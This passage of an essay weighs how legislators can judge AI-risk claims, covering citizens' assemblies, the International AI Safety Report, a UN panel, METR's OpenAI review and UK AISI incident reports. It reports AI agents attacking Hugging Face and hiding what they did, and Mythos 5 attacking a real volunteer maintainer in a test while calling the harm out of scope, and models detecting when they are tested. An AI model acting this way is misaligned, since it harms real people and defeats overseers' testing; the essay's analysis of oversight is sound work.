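Assembly members could still give useful advice without choosing between those experts. An organiser could ask which safeguards they would want if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and which they would want only if it were 10%. Members would only have to say how much they were willing to give up for safety, and a legislator could use their answers whichever expert she believed.

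### What deliberation teaches

To find out whether an assembly taught its members anything, researchers need to question them before and after it, along with similar people who did not attend. Without that comparison group, they might credit the assembly with a change caused by the news. If another attack like the one on Hugging Face had happened between the first and last weekends, for example, everyone might have become more worried.

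Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a deliberative poll on the future of the state, used two comparison groups. More than 700 people deliberated. One comparison group only watched the video briefing, and the other did not see it. Researchers can use this design to separate what the briefing did from what the rest of the event did:

effect of the briefing = change in the video group − change in the group that saw nothing

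effect of everything else = change among participants − change in the video group

Suppose support for a law rises by 14 percentage points among participants, 9 among people who only watched the briefing video, and 3 among people who did neither. The video then accounts for 6 points of the participants' rise, and the discussions and expert sessions for 5. The other 3 would have happened anyway. If nearly all the change came from the video, a legislator should care a great deal about who made it.

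In 2021, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on climate and energy with nearly 1,000 Americans and a control group. The participants' opinions changed significantly on most of about 70 questions. This shows that people do change their minds in these events, even on a technical subject that divides Democrats and Republicans, but it does not show that their new opinions were better.

Questions with known answers are a better test of learning. Researchers can ask members of an AI assembly what a time horizon measures, or whether OpenAI has confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and mark the answers. They can't mark an answer to "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" If the average estimate rose from 5% to 15%, some experts would call this learning and others would say the speakers had frightened people. The same doubt applies to the newcomers at the Harvard event, who heard mainly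 from one worried speaker.

An organiser could measure how much the choice of speakers matters by splitting the members at random. Half would hear the worried experts first and half the sceptics, and everyone would fill in a questionnaire before swapping. If the two halves still disagreed after hearing everyone, the order of the speakers would have affected their conclusions. With 30 people in each half, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, so the test would work better in a deliberative poll, which has more participants.

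### Whether members simply follow the experts

If an assembly's members all defer to the same witness, their vote adds nothing to what the witness said. Suppose 61 members each have a 60% chance of preferring the better of two expert positions. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If they all follow one witness who has a 60% chance of being right, their vote will look more impressive because it is unanimous, but it will be right only 60% of the time.

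Members of real assemblies hear the same witnesses and read the same briefing, so their mistakes are related, but only partly, because they bring different experience to what they hear. A care worker may see at once why a plan to monitor patients with AI would fail on a night shift, even if the computer scientist who proposed it does not.

The French climate convention is an encouraging sign that assembly members can hear expert advice without simply deferring to it. Many economists recommend a carbon tax as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but the members, meeting a few months after major protests over fuel taxes, did not propose one. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the convention and found that the experts and organisers who steered it had significant influence, but that members remained free to choose. However, the carbon tax was partly a question of who should pay, which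 members could judge from their own lives. They would probably rely on experts much more when judging whether an AI system could hide its aims from the people testing it.

Some deference is reasonable, since members who ignored every expert would gain nothing from hearing them, but who chose the experts matters more. An organiser can ask rival camps to name witnesses and agree on the wording of the briefing, and can let members call other witnesses after the first weekend. These measures would help on AI, where the 2023 adversarial collaboration found that each side could learn to summarise the other's arguments well. But someone still has to decide which camps to include. A lawyer who works on surveillance might object to a panel split between people who expect extinction and people who don't, because neither side would discuss the harms that concern her.

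### A global assembly to set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly to help slow AI down. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota argued for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

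Landemore and Tang start by noting that rival chief executives backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but the race continued. They see a race among American companies inside a larger one between the United States and China. The companies can resist regulation by saying that China would win, so ending the race between the two countries would take away their best excuse.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, although many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which is named after an example from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag that will feed them for days, but only if all of them keep to their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter will settle for it if he expects someone else to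 leave.

With invented numbers, the choice for one company looks like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If q is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3. The company should therefore slow down if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will keep to the agreement, even if nobody would punish it for racing.

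Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Outside evaluators working inside the companies can provide some of the verification. But if the companies hire the evaluators and also decide which risk levels count as dangerous, a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. An assembly independent of both sides could be more credible.

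The argument depends on an AI-risk claim, because the race is a stag hunt only if a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if AI stays under control and nothing if it doesn't, and that slowing down together removes the danger. If p is the probability of losing control in a race, racing is worth 6 × (1 − p), which is 3 if p is 50%, as in the table. If p is 10%, racing is worth 5.4, and the company should race even if it is certain that its rival won't. In this example, slowing down together is better only if p is more than a third.

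An assembly could reassure companies and governments that already think racing is very dangerous, but it would not change the incentives of those that think the danger is small. Public support from the chief executives is weak evidence of which view their companies hold, because a company that planned to race would also like its rivals to slow down.

An assembly would also depend on the evaluators for its facts. Its members could not tell whether a company had hidden a training run, so they could not make verification more accurate. They could, however, decide in place of the companies what level of risk is acceptable, which is largely a question of values.

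Speed is another difficulty. Landemore had suggested three stages the month before. First, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. Next, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could amend or replace the earlier drafts. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over time, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

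She cites a 2023 experiment as evidence that the first stage could work. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased than Anthropic's standard one in some areas. The experiment suggests the public can supply usable rules for a chatbot, but it did not test whether people can judge how fast companies should develop more powerful systems.

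The first stage would also put the companies in charge of recording what the public thinks of them. Landemore accepts that using a single company's model would leave no independent record to check, and that models' apparent values are often more extreme than those of the people they would be summarising. She suggests having several models debate one another, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all. Chatbot users are also self-selected, however many there are. She considers these faults tolerable in a temporary draft because people could correct it later, but they may not have time if AI develops as fast as she fears.

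### Why people outside the room should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting assemblies make decisions at all, even well-run ones. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues roughly as follows:

1. An assembly chosen by lot resembles the public when it first meets.
2. Its members then hear evidence, deliberate and change their minds, which is the reason for holding it.
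3. By the end, their opinions may no longer resemble the public's.
4. Someone who was not there has not been through the process that changed them, so she can't tell whether it would have changed her too.
5. If the assembly's decision binds her, she has to defer to it blindly.

On her account, the more an assembly's members learn, the less they can claim to speak for everyone else. If a citizen who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated learns that 60 people like her spent three weekends on the subject and now want a halt, she could reasonably wonder what they heard.

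One reply is that this citizen can't assess the technical evidence herself, so she has to trust someone. An assembly member has no product to sell and no donors to please, and so may be a better guide than a company or a campaigner. This is a good reason for her to treat the assembly's conclusion as evidence, but not to be bound by it. Citizens are also bound by laws made by legislators they disagree with, but they can vote out legislators and can't vote out assembly members.

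Lafont would keep assemblies, which she thinks can help the public by drawing attention to a problem or by showing that existing policy conflicts with what people conclude when they have time to think. The public can then debate the members' reasons. An assembly on AI would serve this purpose better if it published the arguments that changed members' minds and the objections some members still held, along with its recommendations.

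Giraudet and colleagues found that the French convention created agreement among its members but failed to win significant support from the wider public, even though the public had several months to follow it and it dealt with familiar things such as cars and home insulation. A global assembly on the pace of AI would have to persuade billions of people who had never met a member, and two governments that distrust each other.

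Landemore's suggestion of referendums partly answers Lafont's objection, because people outside the assembly would make the final decision. But most voters would not have spent days with the experts, so they would have to decide how far to trust the assembly, much as its members had to decide how far to trust the experts.

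## Bodies that examine AI-risk claims on the public's behalf

A legislator who doubts her own choice of experts can leave part of that choice to a standing body of specialists. Its staff can read what dozens of specialists have said and publish a summary of where they agree and disagree, which a single witness is badly placed to do. If the body also publishes its evidence and methods, journalists and rival specialists can look for mistakes that the legislator would probably miss.

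She still has to decide whether to trust the body. But she makes that decision once, instead of once for every witness, and an institution that lasts for years leaves more evidence about itself than a stranger with five minutes at a microphone. Goldman's tests suggest what to look for:

- **Independent funding.** A body that depends on AI companies, or on people who fear AI, has an interest in what it finds.
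- **Access.** A juror asks whether an eyewitness was at the scene. Investigators who have not seen the records of an incident are poor guides to it, whatever their credentials.
- **Published methods.** Other experts can answer an argument only if they can see how it works.
- **Recorded dissent.** If 30 of a panel's 40 members support a statement, a reader who takes it as unanimous will overestimate the agreement.
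- **Forecasts that people can score.** Without dated predictions, a body never acquires a track record on the questions that matter most.

### Advisers to legislatures

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own source of scientific advice. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. For each study, staff recruited a panel of specialists and interested groups, who criticised the drafts but did not have to endorse the result. OTA usually set out several policies and their likely effects, and left Congress to choose among them.

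The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 reports. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress stopped most private employers from using them that way. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in an OTA paper that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

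OTA closed in 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. The office cost about $20 million a year, and Republicans had won Congress the year before after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Critics said its reports took too long and repeated work that others could do. Some conservatives also thought it was biased against them, and the missile paper had strengthened that impression. OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, but this protected the office only while both parties wanted it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law and could revive the office by funding it.

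The complaint about speed would be more serious for AI. A large OTA study could take 18 months or more. If AI time horizons keep growing eightfold a year, they would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month study (8^1.5 ≈ 23).

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, works on a smaller scale. It is best known for briefings of about four pages. The writers interview researchers, companies, officials and campaigners, and outside specialists review the draft. Like OTA, POST doesn't tell legislators how to vote. A busy member of Parliament may read a briefing that short, but it has little room to explain why two experts disagree. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of OTA's old work.

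### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a regular review of the science. The latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues say that the experts together had full discretion over its content, so governments did not have to approve the text.

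The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has often warned of catastrophe. Sceptics who suspect the report is one-sided can check its list of authors, which has a mix of views that few hearings have included. Sayash Kapoor argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, while David Duvenaud has warned that people could gradually lose their influence to AI.

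The report describes disagreements among experts. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, the report calls research divided on how far the automation of mental work will go. The report also says that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. But readers can't tell how many contributors took each side, or which ones, so they can't use the report as a survey of their views.

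The report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were getting better at some of them, such as working autonomously. It did not estimate the probability of loss of control. Five months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the attack did not refute the report, but a legislator who read only the February edition would have missed some of the year's most important evidence.

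### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established a panel of 40 experts in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Secretary-General had proposed the members after an open call, and no country could have more than two. Broad membership makes it harder to dismiss the panel as one country's project, though American officials who opposed it may still ignore it.

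The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. On the default reading, people neglected basic cybersecurity, and safeguards are not improving as fast as AI's abilities. The panel's graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable either.

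The same announcement says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Wright (2026) repeated the word "unraveling" in the headline, *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. Someone who read only the headline would not learn that the panel had declined to make a prediction.

She should also compare definitions. The UN brief says humans have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Agents that ran unchecked for two days could meet that definition, but would not meet the February report's, since people could still stop them. Someone who quotes the UN panel on "loss of control" may therefore mean something much less severe than a permanent takeover.

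Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Its other members may well have reached their own conclusions, but if the two bodies agree, a legislator shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

### What METR could and could not verify

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went through company records at OpenAI in July and August 2026, a job neither panel had. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

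METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR revised the draft's emphasis and tone as well as its facts.

Some of the evidence was beyond METR's reach:

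- About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had since shut down. METR could read what those agents had written, but could not run the model again to test an explanation.
- METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. But most of them were missing a small amount of the agent's activity, and some seemed to break off early.
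- OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. They did not assess its safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

METR was able to check whether OpenAI had left many agents out of the data it provided. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. A layperson can follow this check, and it is more reassuring than a company's promise that its data is complete.

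METR also disclosed that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what a less cautious draft would have included.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR didn't have that much time. It also lacked the legal powers that let air-accident investigators do this kind of work without an airline's invitation.

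### The UK institute's report on its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it. This protects its independence from AI companies more than from ministers, who also want those companies to invest in Britain.

In July 2026, some of the agents AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed this the next month, along with AISI's own mistakes. Staff had given the agents internet access, turned off the companies' safety filters and not monitored the test live. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agents to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed. These admissions are more credible because AISI had little to gain from making them.

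A reader can also check some of the figures against another source. AISI counted ten runs with unauthorised actions, nine involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involving an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine runs for Mythos 5.

In October AISI published a second investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In the original test, Mythos 5 had described its target, a volunteer who maintained the software, as a simulated character. The investigators wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had better information. They went about it like this:

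1. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack.
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the volunteer was real and had nothing to do with the test.
3. They let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access.
4. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. With all 16, it still went on attacking in all 25 trials. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25. Most of the other models that AISI tested this way also often attacked after saying it would harm someone.

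AISI's result weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o's sensible moral answers, because a model can call an action harmful when asked and still take it. Laypeople often test chatbots by asking them questions, and this result is a strong reason not to rely on the answers as evidence of what an agent will do.

Some of the reasoning in the report is easy to follow. Mythos 5 often argued that the volunteer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. AISI replies that human programmers use AI assistants too. If the file is equally likely whether the volunteer is real or simulated, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. AISI lists 15 such bad arguments and explains what is wrong with each, so a reader can judge whether AISI is being fair.

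She has to take claims about causes more on trust. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training. They also can't tell whether newer Anthropic models attack less because they are safer or because they more often detect that they are being tested.

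AISI investigated a failure of its own test with help from Anthropic, whose model had misbehaved. It also used another Anthropic model to run the simulations and classify the results. It still concluded that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models it tested. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, but the two teams had shared their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for another review.

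### How the bodies compare

| Body | Funding | Access | Published methods | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Congress | Research and interviews | Yes | Panel members could disagree |
| POST | Parliament | Research and interviews | In brief | Briefly, in the text |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly governments | Mostly published research | Yes, with references | In the text, without numbers |
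| UN panel | Through the UN | No power to demand company records | Brief published, unedited | None in its announcement |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee, but free use of models | Deep, within limits OpenAI set | Yes, with limitations | None |
| AISI on its own test | UK government | Full transcripts, little on training | Yes, in detail | Anthropic's separate analysis |

The bodies with the most independent funding tend to have the least access to companies' records. METR has more access but less independent funding. AISI comes closest to having both independence and access, but it was examining itself.

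None of these bodies does much to meet the fifth condition, forecasts that people can score. A scientific panel has good reason to avoid giving a probability of extinction, since nobody could check it in time. It could still predict shorter-range events, such as whether another company will report an attack by its own agents within a year. Publishing each member's probability would also record dissent, and after a few years legislators would know whose judgement had been better.

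### Evaluators whom the companies invite

Brundage and dozens of co-authors (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Most outside evaluators work at an AI company's invitation, and the company can choose whom to invite, what they see and when they leave.

The choice of evaluator can matter even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluator approves a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. An approval is then 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the company can commission five such evaluations, which err independently, and publish only a favourable one, a dangerous model gets at least one approval 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A safe model nearly always does, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. A legislator who sees a favourable evaluation should therefore ask how many others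 the company commissioned, and whether it had agreed in advance to let the evaluators publish.

Evaluators also often judge a model against a threshold that the company has set. Suppose the company will release a model unless it could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the evaluator finds that it couldn't. The finding may be correct and still not reassure someone who thinks "substantial" allows too much help. The evaluator's expertise can't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

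From 2028, a 2026 Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but they will still choose the auditor. An audit of compliance also can't show that the rules are strict enough.

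In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian report based on a TechCrunch story, explains why this could be a large improvement. Evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators inside the company could compare versions from different stages of training and see when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wants to know whether an AI system has ever tried to undermine its own safety training. He says the public currently relies on the companies to look for this and report it truthfully.

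More than 100 people responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are independence, differing viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation and access equal to that of senior staff. They cover four of the five conditions derived from Goldman's tests, omitting forecasts. Protection from retaliation is a useful addition because an evaluator who can lose her funding or face a lawsuit for an unwelcome finding is not independent in practice.

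The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, the sceptic Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in software. These three disagree so much about AI that they are unlikely to have all signed out of loyalty to one camp. Some of the other signers run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and more secure funding if companies met the conditions. This interest is a reason to scrutinise the demand for several evaluators in each company, but not the conflict-of-interest rules, which restrict the evaluators themselves.

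Anthropic has partly kept its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings. This matters because the published version of METR's October estimate of how fast research was moving at Anthropic left out most of the best evidence. Deeper access helps METR reach the right answer, but it doesn't by itself help readers check that answer.

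Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. One of the evaluators Anthropic chose is the consultancy Accenture, which announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services that use Anthropic's models. This appears to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. A journalist can find such a connection without technical knowledge.

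OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Anyone can compare Altman's promise with the agreements, and a senator could ask him when OpenAI will provide that access.

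### How courts screen experts

For more than a century, American judges have decided which experts a jury may hear, usually with no training in the expert's subject. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to present the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. An appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to allow it because the method was not yet generally accepted in its field. New York's state courts still use a version of this rule.

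The *Frye* rule lets a judge rely on what specialists think, but the judge has to decide which specialists to count. Safety researchers might generally accept a method for detecting deception in AI that most other machine-learning researchers would question. Almost any method passes more easily when the judge defines the field narrowly.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges a more active role in assessing expert testimony. A judge may consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". Levy makes much the same objection to Goldman's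 tests.

METR's time horizon would do fairly well by the *Daubert* standards, since its method is published and other people have redone the statistics. Hinton's or LeCun's probability of extinction would do badly, because neither has a known error rate and nobody can test them in time. A court can exclude both forecasts and rule against the side with the burden of proof, but a legislature that excluded them would in effect be choosing to keep existing law. A committee would do better to have every witness answer the *Daubert* questions in writing and then decide how much weight to give the testimony.

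Judges can also appoint their own experts. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, none of whom worked for either side. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases in question. A legislature could appoint such a panel for one disputed question about AI and close it down afterwards.

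### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed something more ambitious in 1967, and a presidential advisory group worked out a procedure in 1976. A "science court" would consider only disputed facts that mattered to a public decision:

1. Scientists on each side would list the factual claims they thought important.
2. Each side would say which of the other's claims it accepted, and the court would publish those.
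3. The two sides would argue about the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields.
4. The panel would publish its judgement of the facts and say nothing about policy.

Judges from neighbouring fields would know enough to follow the arguments and would have less at stake than the people making them. Using such judges might work well for a question such as how much of an OpenAI model's reasoning humans could no longer read. It would work less well for the chance of an AI takeover, because experts from neighbouring fields also disagree about that, and an official verdict could make a guess look like a finding.

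Nobody has held a science court as the group designed it. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, proposed one to settle whether a high-voltage power line endangered the health of farmers along its route, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Many of the farmers objected to the line crossing their land, and a court limited to health effects could not have ruled on that. People who oppose AI because it threatens their work, or because they never agreed to the risk, would have the same complaint about a court limited to whether AI is dangerous.

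A legislature could use the procedure's first two steps without setting up a court. Committee staff could ask opposing witnesses to exchange lists of claims a week before a hearing and mark the ones they accept. Senators could then spend their five minutes each on the claims still in dispute.
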